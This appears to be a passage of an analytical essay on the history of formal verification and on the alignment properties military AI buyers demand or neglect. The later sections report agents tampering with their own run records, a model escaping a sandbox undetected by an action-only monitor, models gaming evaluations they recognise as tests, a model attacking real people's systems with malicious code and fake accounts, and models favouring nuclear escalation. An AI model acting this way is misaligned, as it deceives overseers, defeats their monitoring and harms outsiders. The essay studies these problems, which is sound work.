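The team proved properties of SIFT's design and much less about its code. In 1983 NASA asked outside specialists to review the work, and they complained that publications about SIFT had misled readers about how much the team had proved. Other SRI researchers later used proof software to check the published argument that SIFT's method kept its processors' clocks in step. They found several flaws in the argument, although the method worked.

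### Driverless trains in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in October 1998 with driverless trains. The transport authority, RATP, needed evidence that the software would not let trains collide. Its supplier, Matra Transport, used the B method, a way of developing programs and proofs together.

The engineers began with a short mathematical model and the properties it must always have, such as two trains never having permission to enter the same section of track. They proved that every operation in the model preserved those properties. Then they rewrote the model in more detail, proving that each version was faithful to the one before, until software could translate the last version into the programming language Ada. This links the design proof to the code proof, but the translator still has to be checked separately.

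According to Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, the safety software took 115,000 lines of B, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada. Of the 27,800 proofs required, proof software completed about 92 per cent automatically, and people guided it through the rest in 7.1 person-months, or roughly 15 proofs per working day. The developers skipped the usual tests of individual program units and reported finding no bugs in the proved code during later tests or the first period of service.

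Line 14's code was almost nine times as long as the seL4 kernel, and engineers had proved it more than a decade earlier. But size alone overstates the Metro's achievement, because its engineers wrote the code to be easy to prove, whereas a kernel has to manage memory and devices in ways that make proofs much harder. Trains also have a simple safe response, braking. Software that never let a train leave the station would satisfy the rule against collisions, so RATP still needed ordinary tests to find out whether the line would run on time.

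### Intel's division error

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that Intel's new Pentium chip divided some numbers incorrectly. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip looked up parts of each answer in a table, and five entries were wrong.

Intel had already discovered the fault but had not announced it. The company estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip but also made a competing one, estimated once every 24 days. The two companies made different assumptions about how many divisions people do and which numbers they use. Nobody could have tested every case, because the standard 64-bit format has 2^104 pairs of numbers even without counting signs and exponents. At a billion tests a second, that would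 take more than 600 trillion years.

Intel first offered replacement chips only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After a public outcry, it offered them to everyone. The affair cost Intel $475 million, and the company then greatly expanded its use of formal verification. By the time it designed the Core i7, released in 2008, proof had replaced much of the testing of the chip's arithmetic circuits. Its competitor AMD had the K5 chip's division method proved correct in 1995, using a successor to the Boyer-Moore theorem prover that SRI had used in its early security work.

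Arithmetic was a good candidate for proof because everybody agrees on the right answer, but Intel also chose to verify it thoroughly because it had just lost a great deal of money over an arithmetic error. In January 2018 researchers announced that programs could steal secrets from each other on most modern Intel chips by measuring small timing differences. These were covert channels, which military-funded researchers had been studying since the 1970s. A proof that a chip divides correctly does not rule out such leaks.

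### VIPER and the meaning of "proof"

The British defence ministry distrusted commercial chips several years before the Pentium error. According to Cullyer's *Hardware integrity*, the ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) had found that manufacturers described their chips' instructions imprecisely and changed the designs while the chips were on sale. RSRE therefore designed its own simple 32-bit processor, VIPER, for equipment in which a mistake could kill people, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors, medical instruments and weapons.

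RSRE described VIPER at several levels. The top level specified what each instruction should do, the next broke instructions into steps, and the lower ones described the chip's main blocks and then its logic gates. If each level matches the one above, the gates do what the top level specifies. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used proof software to show that the top two levels matched, and completed part of the proof that the third matched the second. RSRE relied heavily on simulation for the circuits, and nobody finished a formal proof of the whole chain.

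VIPER's verification was still unusually good evidence for a microprocessor at the time, but the chip's promoters overstated it by presenting VIPER as mathematically proven correct. Cohn warned that a proof can only concern a description of a chip, not the silicon itself. NASA paid specialists in Texas to review the work, and in 1990 they also found the verification incomplete.

Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed VIPER and sold few chips, sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented the design. Charter went out of business before the case came to trial, so no judge decided what "proof" means. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) concluded that the dispute revealed "fundamental disagreement" about the word. An engineer might use it for any convincing combination of simulation and mathematics, but a logician would require every step. Charter's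 customers would have learned more from a list of which levels had been connected and the method used for each. The reviewers of SIFT had made a similar complaint to a civilian sponsor, so military secrecy or salesmanship cannot be the whole explanation.

The British Ministry of Defence continued to demand proof. Its Interim Defence Standard 00-55, dated 5 April 1991, required contractors to use formal methods for safety-critical software in defence equipment, and a companion standard helped them decide when the requirement applied. The aim was to prevent accidents, whereas the Orange Book had required mathematical proof that a design kept secrets. This suggests that military sponsors do not all choose secrecy as the property to verify. Later versions of the British standard dropped the explicit requirement for formal methods, much as the Orange Book's drafters had dropped code proof.

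By the mid-1990s MacKenzie and Pottinger thought that leadership in formal verification was passing from security to safety, and that Europe was becoming more important. They also saw security and safety beginning to merge. On some Boeing 777s, the entertainment screens were physically connected to computers that controlled the flight, so Boeing's developers had to make sure passengers could not interfere with those computers. The developers tested the separation between programs by attacking it, a technique they took from military computer security.

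### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, the cost of proof limited what every sponsor could verify. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests whether programs crash when given huge numbers of unusual inputs.

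EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how researchers turned the expectations of 239 existing test programs into mathematical statements. Claude wrote proofs that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, each compiled program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A small checking program accepted or rejected the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

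The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) have hundreds of times as many lines as the seL4 proof. Line counts exaggerate the achievement, because software can write very long-winded proofs and "does not crash" is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4, which covers everything the kernel does. Even so, specialists needed 11 person-years to prove one kernel correct.

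OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading data files. In two other projects, Claude verified more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows the published standard, and it wrote a verified interpreter for part of Python. On 1.7 million randomly generated programs, the interpreter gave the same result as the usual version of Python 99.95 per cent of the time. OpenNET describes the roughly 850 differences as known edge cases.

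The guarantees for the 123 libraries apply only to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and only to programs that do one thing at a time. They do not cover faults in real hardware.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change the economics of verification, partly because a model's mistakes do little harm when a checker rejects every invalid proof. The checker can't detect a poorly chosen property, though. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications and models have become the main obstacle as proofs have become easier to produce. They work for a company that sells such expertise, but the 123 libraries support their argument. Anthropic could work quickly because almost every program should avoid crashing, so nobody had to write down what each library was for. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notices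 a similar change, with programmers now asking which properties they can prove instead of how to prove a property.

### The military cases compared

The table adds VIPER to the nine American cases.

| Case | Sponsor's main fear | Property demanded | Method | What went unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlwind and SAGE | Computers failing during an attack | Reliability and availability | Marginal checking, paired computers | How many bombers the defence would stop |
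| Nuclear weapons | Accidental or unauthorised use, or failure to launch | Strict limits on accidents; no action without authority | Separate barriers, independent analysis of code | Whether an order was justified |
| Missile warning | Reacting too late | Fast warning | Two kinds of sensor, duty officers' judgement | Messages leaving NORAD's computers |
| Orange Book | Spies copying secrets | Confidentiality | Design proof | Availability and most of the code |
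| Strategic Defense Initiative | Soviet missiles | An effective or at least deterrent defence | Simulation | Performance in a real battle |
| Human-machine teaming | Overloaded crews, and later pilots who distrust AI | Speed, capacity and trust | Exercises and test flights | How often people catch the machine's mistakes |
| DARPA's drone and helicopter | An enemy taking control | Only authorised commands take effect | Code proof, red teams | Whether an authorised command was harmful |
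| DARPA's machine learning | Deceived or unpredictable AI | Robustness, agreement with a trusted person | Staged attacks, statistical comparison | Concealed goals, refusal of unlawful orders |
| Frontier AI rules | Falling behind rivals, interference by suppliers | Reliability, robustness, steerability, controllability | Contract clauses and standard tests | How often the AI makes mistakes in use |
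| VIPER | Faulty chips in critical equipment | The chip matches its specification | Partial proof, simulation | Parts of the chain from specification to circuits |

In several cases, engineers verify that a weapon or drone obeys an authorised user and leave it to the chain of command to decide whether the user's orders are right. Civilian proofs often have a similar limit. For example, Line 14's software does not check whether the timetable is sensible, and Clark and Wilson's rules do not check whether a company needs new desks. This must be partly because good decisions are hard to specify.

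Clark and Wilson specified a partial defence against bad decisions by authorised people, which was to require several of them to take part. The DARPA team that rebuilt the drone let a legitimate user issue any command. Among the military cases, nuclear weapons come closest to Clark and Wilson's commercial approach, because a launch crew needs a code from higher command.

Nuclear weapons are an exception in other ways too. The Air Force still applies a numerical limit from 1968 and pays independent checkers to look for hidden functions, while other military buyers waived or weakened demanding requirements when they became expensive. The Air Force kept its requirements partly because the weapons could endanger the sponsor itself and civilian leaders applied pressure. It also had no cheaper commercial warhead to switch to, whereas offices could replace an A1 computer with an ordinary one.

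Military sponsors with the same fear could still behave very differently. The NSA's communications security specialists were used to telling companies exactly what to build and keeping the details secret, and they accepted codes that an enemy had a tiny chance of breaking. Computer security researchers, many of them academics who needed to publish, wanted proof that nobody could break in. George Jelen, an NSA officer quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger, reasoned that if a system were provably impenetrable, there would be "nothing gained from secrecy".

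ARPA gave researchers much more freedom, and many in the armed forces suspected it of neglecting their needs. The Anderson panel complained in 1972 that ARPA's projects followed the researchers' interests instead of tackling computer security as a whole. The NSA gradually brought computer security under the same management as its older work, and by 1990 it had taken over research and evaluation from the centre that Walker had hoped to keep separate.

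### Weighing the explanations

The best tests of the hypothesis that sponsors paid to check what they feared are cases with separate evidence of the fear, because inferring the fear from the spending would be circular. Some of these cases count against the hypothesis. Air defence commanders wrote urgently about jamming, but the money to counter it came slowly. The Pentagon's advisers knew that Patriot crews had trouble identifying friendly aircraft, but nobody found enough support for a proper solution. Fear influenced spending more when the people who felt it controlled the budget.

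Work at SRI provides stronger evidence for the hypothesis. In the 1970s its computer scientists worked on the Provably Secure Operating System for agencies concerned with secrets and on SIFT for an agency concerned with aircraft. Karl Levitt worked on both. The projects shared many methods, but the first tried to prove that information would not leak and the second that a computer would survive its own faults. The researchers' interests help explain why both projects used mathematical proof, but not why they tried to prove different properties. The sponsors' needs explain that difference well.

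Ease of verification explains more about how far the work got. Engineers completed proofs about train collisions, division, software crashes and the behaviour of a small kernel, all of which could be specified exactly. Nobody proved that a missile defence would work, however great the fear. But ease doesn't reliably predict what sponsors will attempt. NASA chose a reliability target that no test could confirm, while NORAD left out a simple check on its outgoing messages until the omission had caused false alarms.

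Markets had their largest effect after the research was over. Weak demand ended Digital's secure VAX and left VIPER with few buyers, despite impressive evidence for both. Intel kept investing in proof because a single error had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars and it sold enough chips to spread the cost of preventing another. RATP did not need a large market because it was buying for its own railway, and it would have been responsible for a collision.

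Military sponsorship seems to have most strongly influenced which properties were verified where the armed forces paid for the research and few other customers wanted the result, as with multilevel secrecy. Its influence was weaker where civilian sponsors had similar concerns. Airlines and railways also needed computers that kept working and did not kill people, and they would probably have paid for much of that verification even if the armed forces had not.

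## Which alignment properties military buyers ask for and which they leave out

An alignment property concerns whether an AI system tries to carry out the intentions of the people it answers to or is meant to serve. A military AI answers to a commander but is meant to serve a country. The commander and the country usually want the same thing, except when the commander gives an unlawful order. Most of the earlier cases suggest that military buyers will pay to check that the system obeys the commander.

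| Property | What it means | Who suffers first without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable performance | It does the specified task under the stated conditions | The forces using it |
| Resistance to attack | It keeps working when an enemy tampers with it or its data | The forces using it |
| Obedience | It pursues what the commander intends | The commander |
| Correctability | People can stop it or change what it is doing | The commander and anyone nearby |
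| Independence from the vendor | The supplier cannot switch it off or alter it | The forces using it |
| Honesty | It tells its operator what it has found and done, and how sure it is | The operator |
| Legible reasoning | The reasoning it writes down reveals why it acts | The people monitoring it |
| Consistency | It behaves the same in tests and in use | Anyone who relied on the tests |
| Refusal | It does not carry out clearly unlawful orders | The victims of the order |
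| Protection of outsiders | It avoids harming people who have no part in the task | Civilians |
| Restraint | It does not push a crisis towards a wider war without good reason | People on both sides |
| Resistance to misuse | It does not help its own leaders take or keep power illegally | The public |

If military sponsors pay to check for what they fear, they should ask for properties whose absence hurts their own forces and neglect those whose absence mainly hurts other people. They should then want honesty, legible reasoning and consistency more than refusal, even though those three are hard to verify and refusal is easier to test. If ease of verification matters more to them, they should favor refusal.

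### What buyers already demand

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security, covers reliable performance, resistance to attack, obedience, correctability and independence from the vendor in some form. Obedience comes under "steerability", the ability to make a system pursue what the White House calls "a given set of objectives". Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, paraphrases this as "steerable to the commander's intent" in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The two versions differ slightly, because a set of objectives could include obeying the law even when that conflicts with the commander's intent.

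Research funding is following these demands. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, and to plan a range for testing AI, if Congress funds it. DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes tested resistance to attack, and its In the Moment programme measured how closely an AI's choices match those of a trusted person.

However, demanding a property takes less work than checking it. According to Eisner, GAO surveyed ten military AI projects and found that officials for six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. This suggests that officials are looking for risks, but someone also has to follow up on the ones they find, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacant posts in the office that teaches its staff about Responsible AI.

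### Honesty towards the operator

Pentagon contracts must now require language models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. An AI agent can also mislead its operator about its own actions. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AI monitoring. A false account of a mission could cause a commander to lose the next battle, so the armed forces have a strong reason to demand that agents report their own actions honestly too.

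Military buyers also want to deceive their enemies, which complicates a specification for honesty. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action. When the stakes were low, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once the crisis became nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. This skill could be useful against an enemy, but disastrous if the model misled its own headquarters. The specification therefore has to state whom the model may deceive, and testers have to check that the model never confuses the enemy with its own side.

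### Legible reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well this monitoring works before companies release new models. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

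One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. Models have also become better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, although this is still difficult over tens of thousands of words.

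In another test, researchers told models to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. The researchers had switched off Claude Mythos 5.2's safeguards. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

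Part of the trend comes from how companies make models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) finds that better initial training improves a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, while later training by trial and error can increase its control over what it writes. The paper predicts that monitoring models by reading their written reasoning will become harder as they improve.

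NSPM-11 requires that people be able to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes". An agency could claim to meet this requirement by recording every action a model takes, but the sandbox test shows how much a monitor can miss if it sees only actions. Independence from the vendor also makes monitoring harder, because when an agency runs its own copy of a model on a classified network, the engineers who know the model best cannot watch what it does there.

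### Behaving the same in tests and in use

Military exercises gave the armed forces misleading results long before AI. During Sky Shield, for example, American bomber crews held back some of their jamming. An AI model may also behave differently in a test if it can detect that it is being tested.

凤凰网科技 reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs in one UK AISI test, though a model can consider this without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more worrying result from Anthropic's own audit, in which readings from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts. But cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

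Asking the model is unlikely to settle the matter. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Suppose a model disobeys in 5 per cent of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 1 per cent, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make the testers more confident in that figure without correcting it.

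Agents that recognise and game tests should alarm a military buyer, since test results are often all it has to judge them by. In its AI Forge agenda, DARPA already asks for tests that agents cannot recognise and game. The armed forces may be better placed than most buyers to design such tests, because they hold records of real operations that testers could replay. But NSPM-11 does not mention the problem, and no public American military requirement appears to address it.

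### Refusing unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It calls agents that would break the law for their superiors "AI henchmen". Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and a government staffed largely by henchmen would lose that protection. The threat of lawsuits is a weak substitute, because officials and the state often have legal immunity.

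Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines depended on programmers translating laws into code, which works for a speed limit but not for a phrase such as "excessive force". Current models can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. The proposal also has a precedent in the law of agency. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes the proposal's argument that this law developed on the assumption that human agents must still obey the law, whatever the person they work for wants.

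*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI agents refuse unlawful orders before giving them any official power. More than 30 researchers contributed to a follow-up, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Military buyers have shown much less interest. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to comply with applicable laws, and a model that carried out an unlawful order would arguably violate that requirement. But the memorandum does not define refusal as a property or call for testing it.

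Commanders have a reason to be wary of refusals. Suppose a model receives 10,000 orders, ten of them clearly unlawful. If it refuses nine of those ten and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the lawful orders, it will block about 100 lawful orders to stop nine unlawful ones.

A model can question an order instead of obeying it or refusing outright. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes machines, such as guide robots, that respond to a dangerous command by requesting clarification or proposing an alternative, and override it only if necessary. A military model could refer any order it flags as unlawful to a second officer for confirmation. In the example above, it would refer about 109 orders. At two minutes each, the confirmations would take less than four hours in total, but even a two-minute delay is far too long when a missile is approaching.

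Another approach is to put the check outside the model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording who authorised each attack and adding a "legal interlock" that blocks any attack outside the mission plan. The commander and a legal officer would still decide whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable. The interlock would stop a model from choosing its own targets, but it would not block an unlawful attack that the plan included.

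### Civilians and other outsiders

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left its internet connection on and switched off its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

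*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

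In 1979, NORAD's displays showed a simulated attack as a real one. Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake, treating real people as simulated. A military hacking agent that mistook real systems for simulated ones could spread an attack from a practice network to a hospital's computers.

The introduction to NSPM-11 expresses the hope that AI will enable operations that "minimize harm to civilians", but the part that sets requirements does not include this goal. Officials could turn it into a requirement by specifying, for example, how often a targeting system may label a civilian vehicle as military.

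### Avoiding escalation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight language models to advise countries on nuclear policy. Half of its 151 scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The benchmark varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

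In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 per cent of answers recommended threatening to use them. On average, the models chose one of these two options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap between the two countries may partly reflect real differences in their policies.

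The advice also varied between runs. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The three models in Payne's experiment, which played 21 games against each other, seemed far more willing to use nuclear weapons:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
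|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% |

GPT-5.2 rarely crossed this threshold in games without a deadline but did so in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how they counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games. The rest probably comes from their designs. Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating, and every game produced a winner, which may have made concessions look like defeat. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions and had no answers from human experts for comparison. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced,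 so the exact rates matter less than how easily they changed.

A buyer that tested only for reliability would notice unstable advice but could miss advice that was consistently aggressive. In one benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer all five times to 72 per cent of escalation questions, the highest share of any model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

Military buyers seem less likely to neglect restraint than refusal, because an unnecessary war would be a disaster for them too. But in missile warning, they worried more about reacting too late than about overreacting. The American promise to keep people in control of nuclear decisions does not cover the advice those people receive, and no public requirement appears to limit how readily a model may recommend force.

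### Misuse by the chain of command

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need other people's help. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may refuse to carry out an illegal decree. If AI systems that obeyed a single leader replaced these people, that leader could seize power without persuading anyone.

In one of its scenarios, the armed forces buy robots during a confrontation with a rival country. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but they aren't trained on which to put first when the two conflict, so some of them obey illegal orders. The scenario assumes AI much more capable than anything available in 2025, and Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons. The scenario is an argument about incentives and gives no evidence that such a coup is likely soon.

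Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, in which a model appears to follow the rules while serving one person or company. The Pentagon shares part of this worry, as it accused Anthropic of being a potential saboteur. A good test for hidden loyalty to a supplier might also detect hidden loyalty to an official. But it would miss a model that openly obeys a president's unlawful order, because that obedience isn't hidden, and such a model might score very well on steerability.

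Forethought's proposed remedies include buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup. NSPM-11 tells agencies to buy from several vendors, but its purpose is to avoid depending on one vendor rather than to prevent a coup. A limit on how many armed systems one person can command would be fairly easy to specify, and engineers could enforce it with the kind of verified access controls that DARPA tested on its helicopter. No public American requirement seems to include such a limit, and difficulty is a poor explanation for its absence.

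### Reasons to leave these limits to people

The laws of war bind military buyers whether or not a contract mentions them. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as authority used "to accomplish a lawful objective", so a commander who orders a massacre is arguably acting outside it. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that its interlock would not replace the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. These rules are a good reason to hold commanders responsible but a weaker reason not to test the machine, because armies teach soldiers to refuse criminal orders even though the same laws already forbid officers to give them.

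Commanders also dislike unpredictable weapons. A targeting system that mistakes buses for tanks may mistake friendly trucks for tanks too, so an army that tests it for its own safety will protect some civilians. This argument applies when the same failure endangers both soldiers and civilians, but not when a system reliably does something harmful that its commander wants.

A further objection, raised in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, is that elected governments rather than companies should set the limits on military AI. Voters cannot remove a company's chief executive, and a model trained to refuse whatever its maker disapproves of would give the maker a veto over lawful operations. O'Keefe and colleagues largely accept this point, and they prefer to align AI with the law because they consider law a more legitimate standard than a developer's values.

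Nguyen also wants Congress to set the limits by statute. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who assessed NSPM-11 alongside Nguyen, supports making human commanders accountable, but he warns that this works only if the people enforcing the rules "respect institutional checks and balances". The objection is therefore persuasive against limits a vendor chooses alone, but much less so against a law requiring military AI to refuse clearly criminal orders, since elected representatives would have passed it.

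### Four forecasts

The sponsor hypothesis gets only weak support from its match with NSPM-11, because anyone who had read the memorandum could have drawn up the same list of demands and omissions. Requirements that officials have not yet written would be a fairer test, and some may come soon. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that the Pentagon was moving ahead with a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

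The following forecasts run to the end of 2027 and concern American military AI. The probabilities are rough judgements.

| Forecast | Probability | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A public contract, purchase notice or test standard will require evidence that a model has no concealed goals or behaves the same in tests and in use | 60% | No such requirement appears |
| No public contract, purchase notice or test standard will set a minimum rate at which a general-purpose model must refuse clearly unlawful orders | 90% | One does |
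| If the Autonomous Warfare Command publishes requirements for a weapon, they will cover jamming or hacking but set no numerical limit on mistaken attacks on civilians | 80% | They leave out jamming and hacking, or include such a limit |
| If a binding rule requires military AI to refuse unlawful orders, Congress, a court or the White House will have imposed it | 75% | The Pentagon adopts it on its own initiative |

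The forecast about concealed goals is the riskiest and the most informative. These properties are very hard to verify, so if a buyer required them anyway, that would suggest that fear influenced the requirement more than ease of verification did. The forecast about who imposes a refusal rule follows the precedent of the locks that civilian leaders demanded for nuclear weapons under Kennedy.

Secrecy could distort the results. A classified requirement to refuse unlawful orders would make the second forecast look correct. The first could look wrong if tests for concealed goals were classified. The clearest evidence against the sponsor hypothesis would be the Pentagon publishing, without outside pressure, how often a system must refuse unlawful orders before it asks for any evidence about concealed goals.
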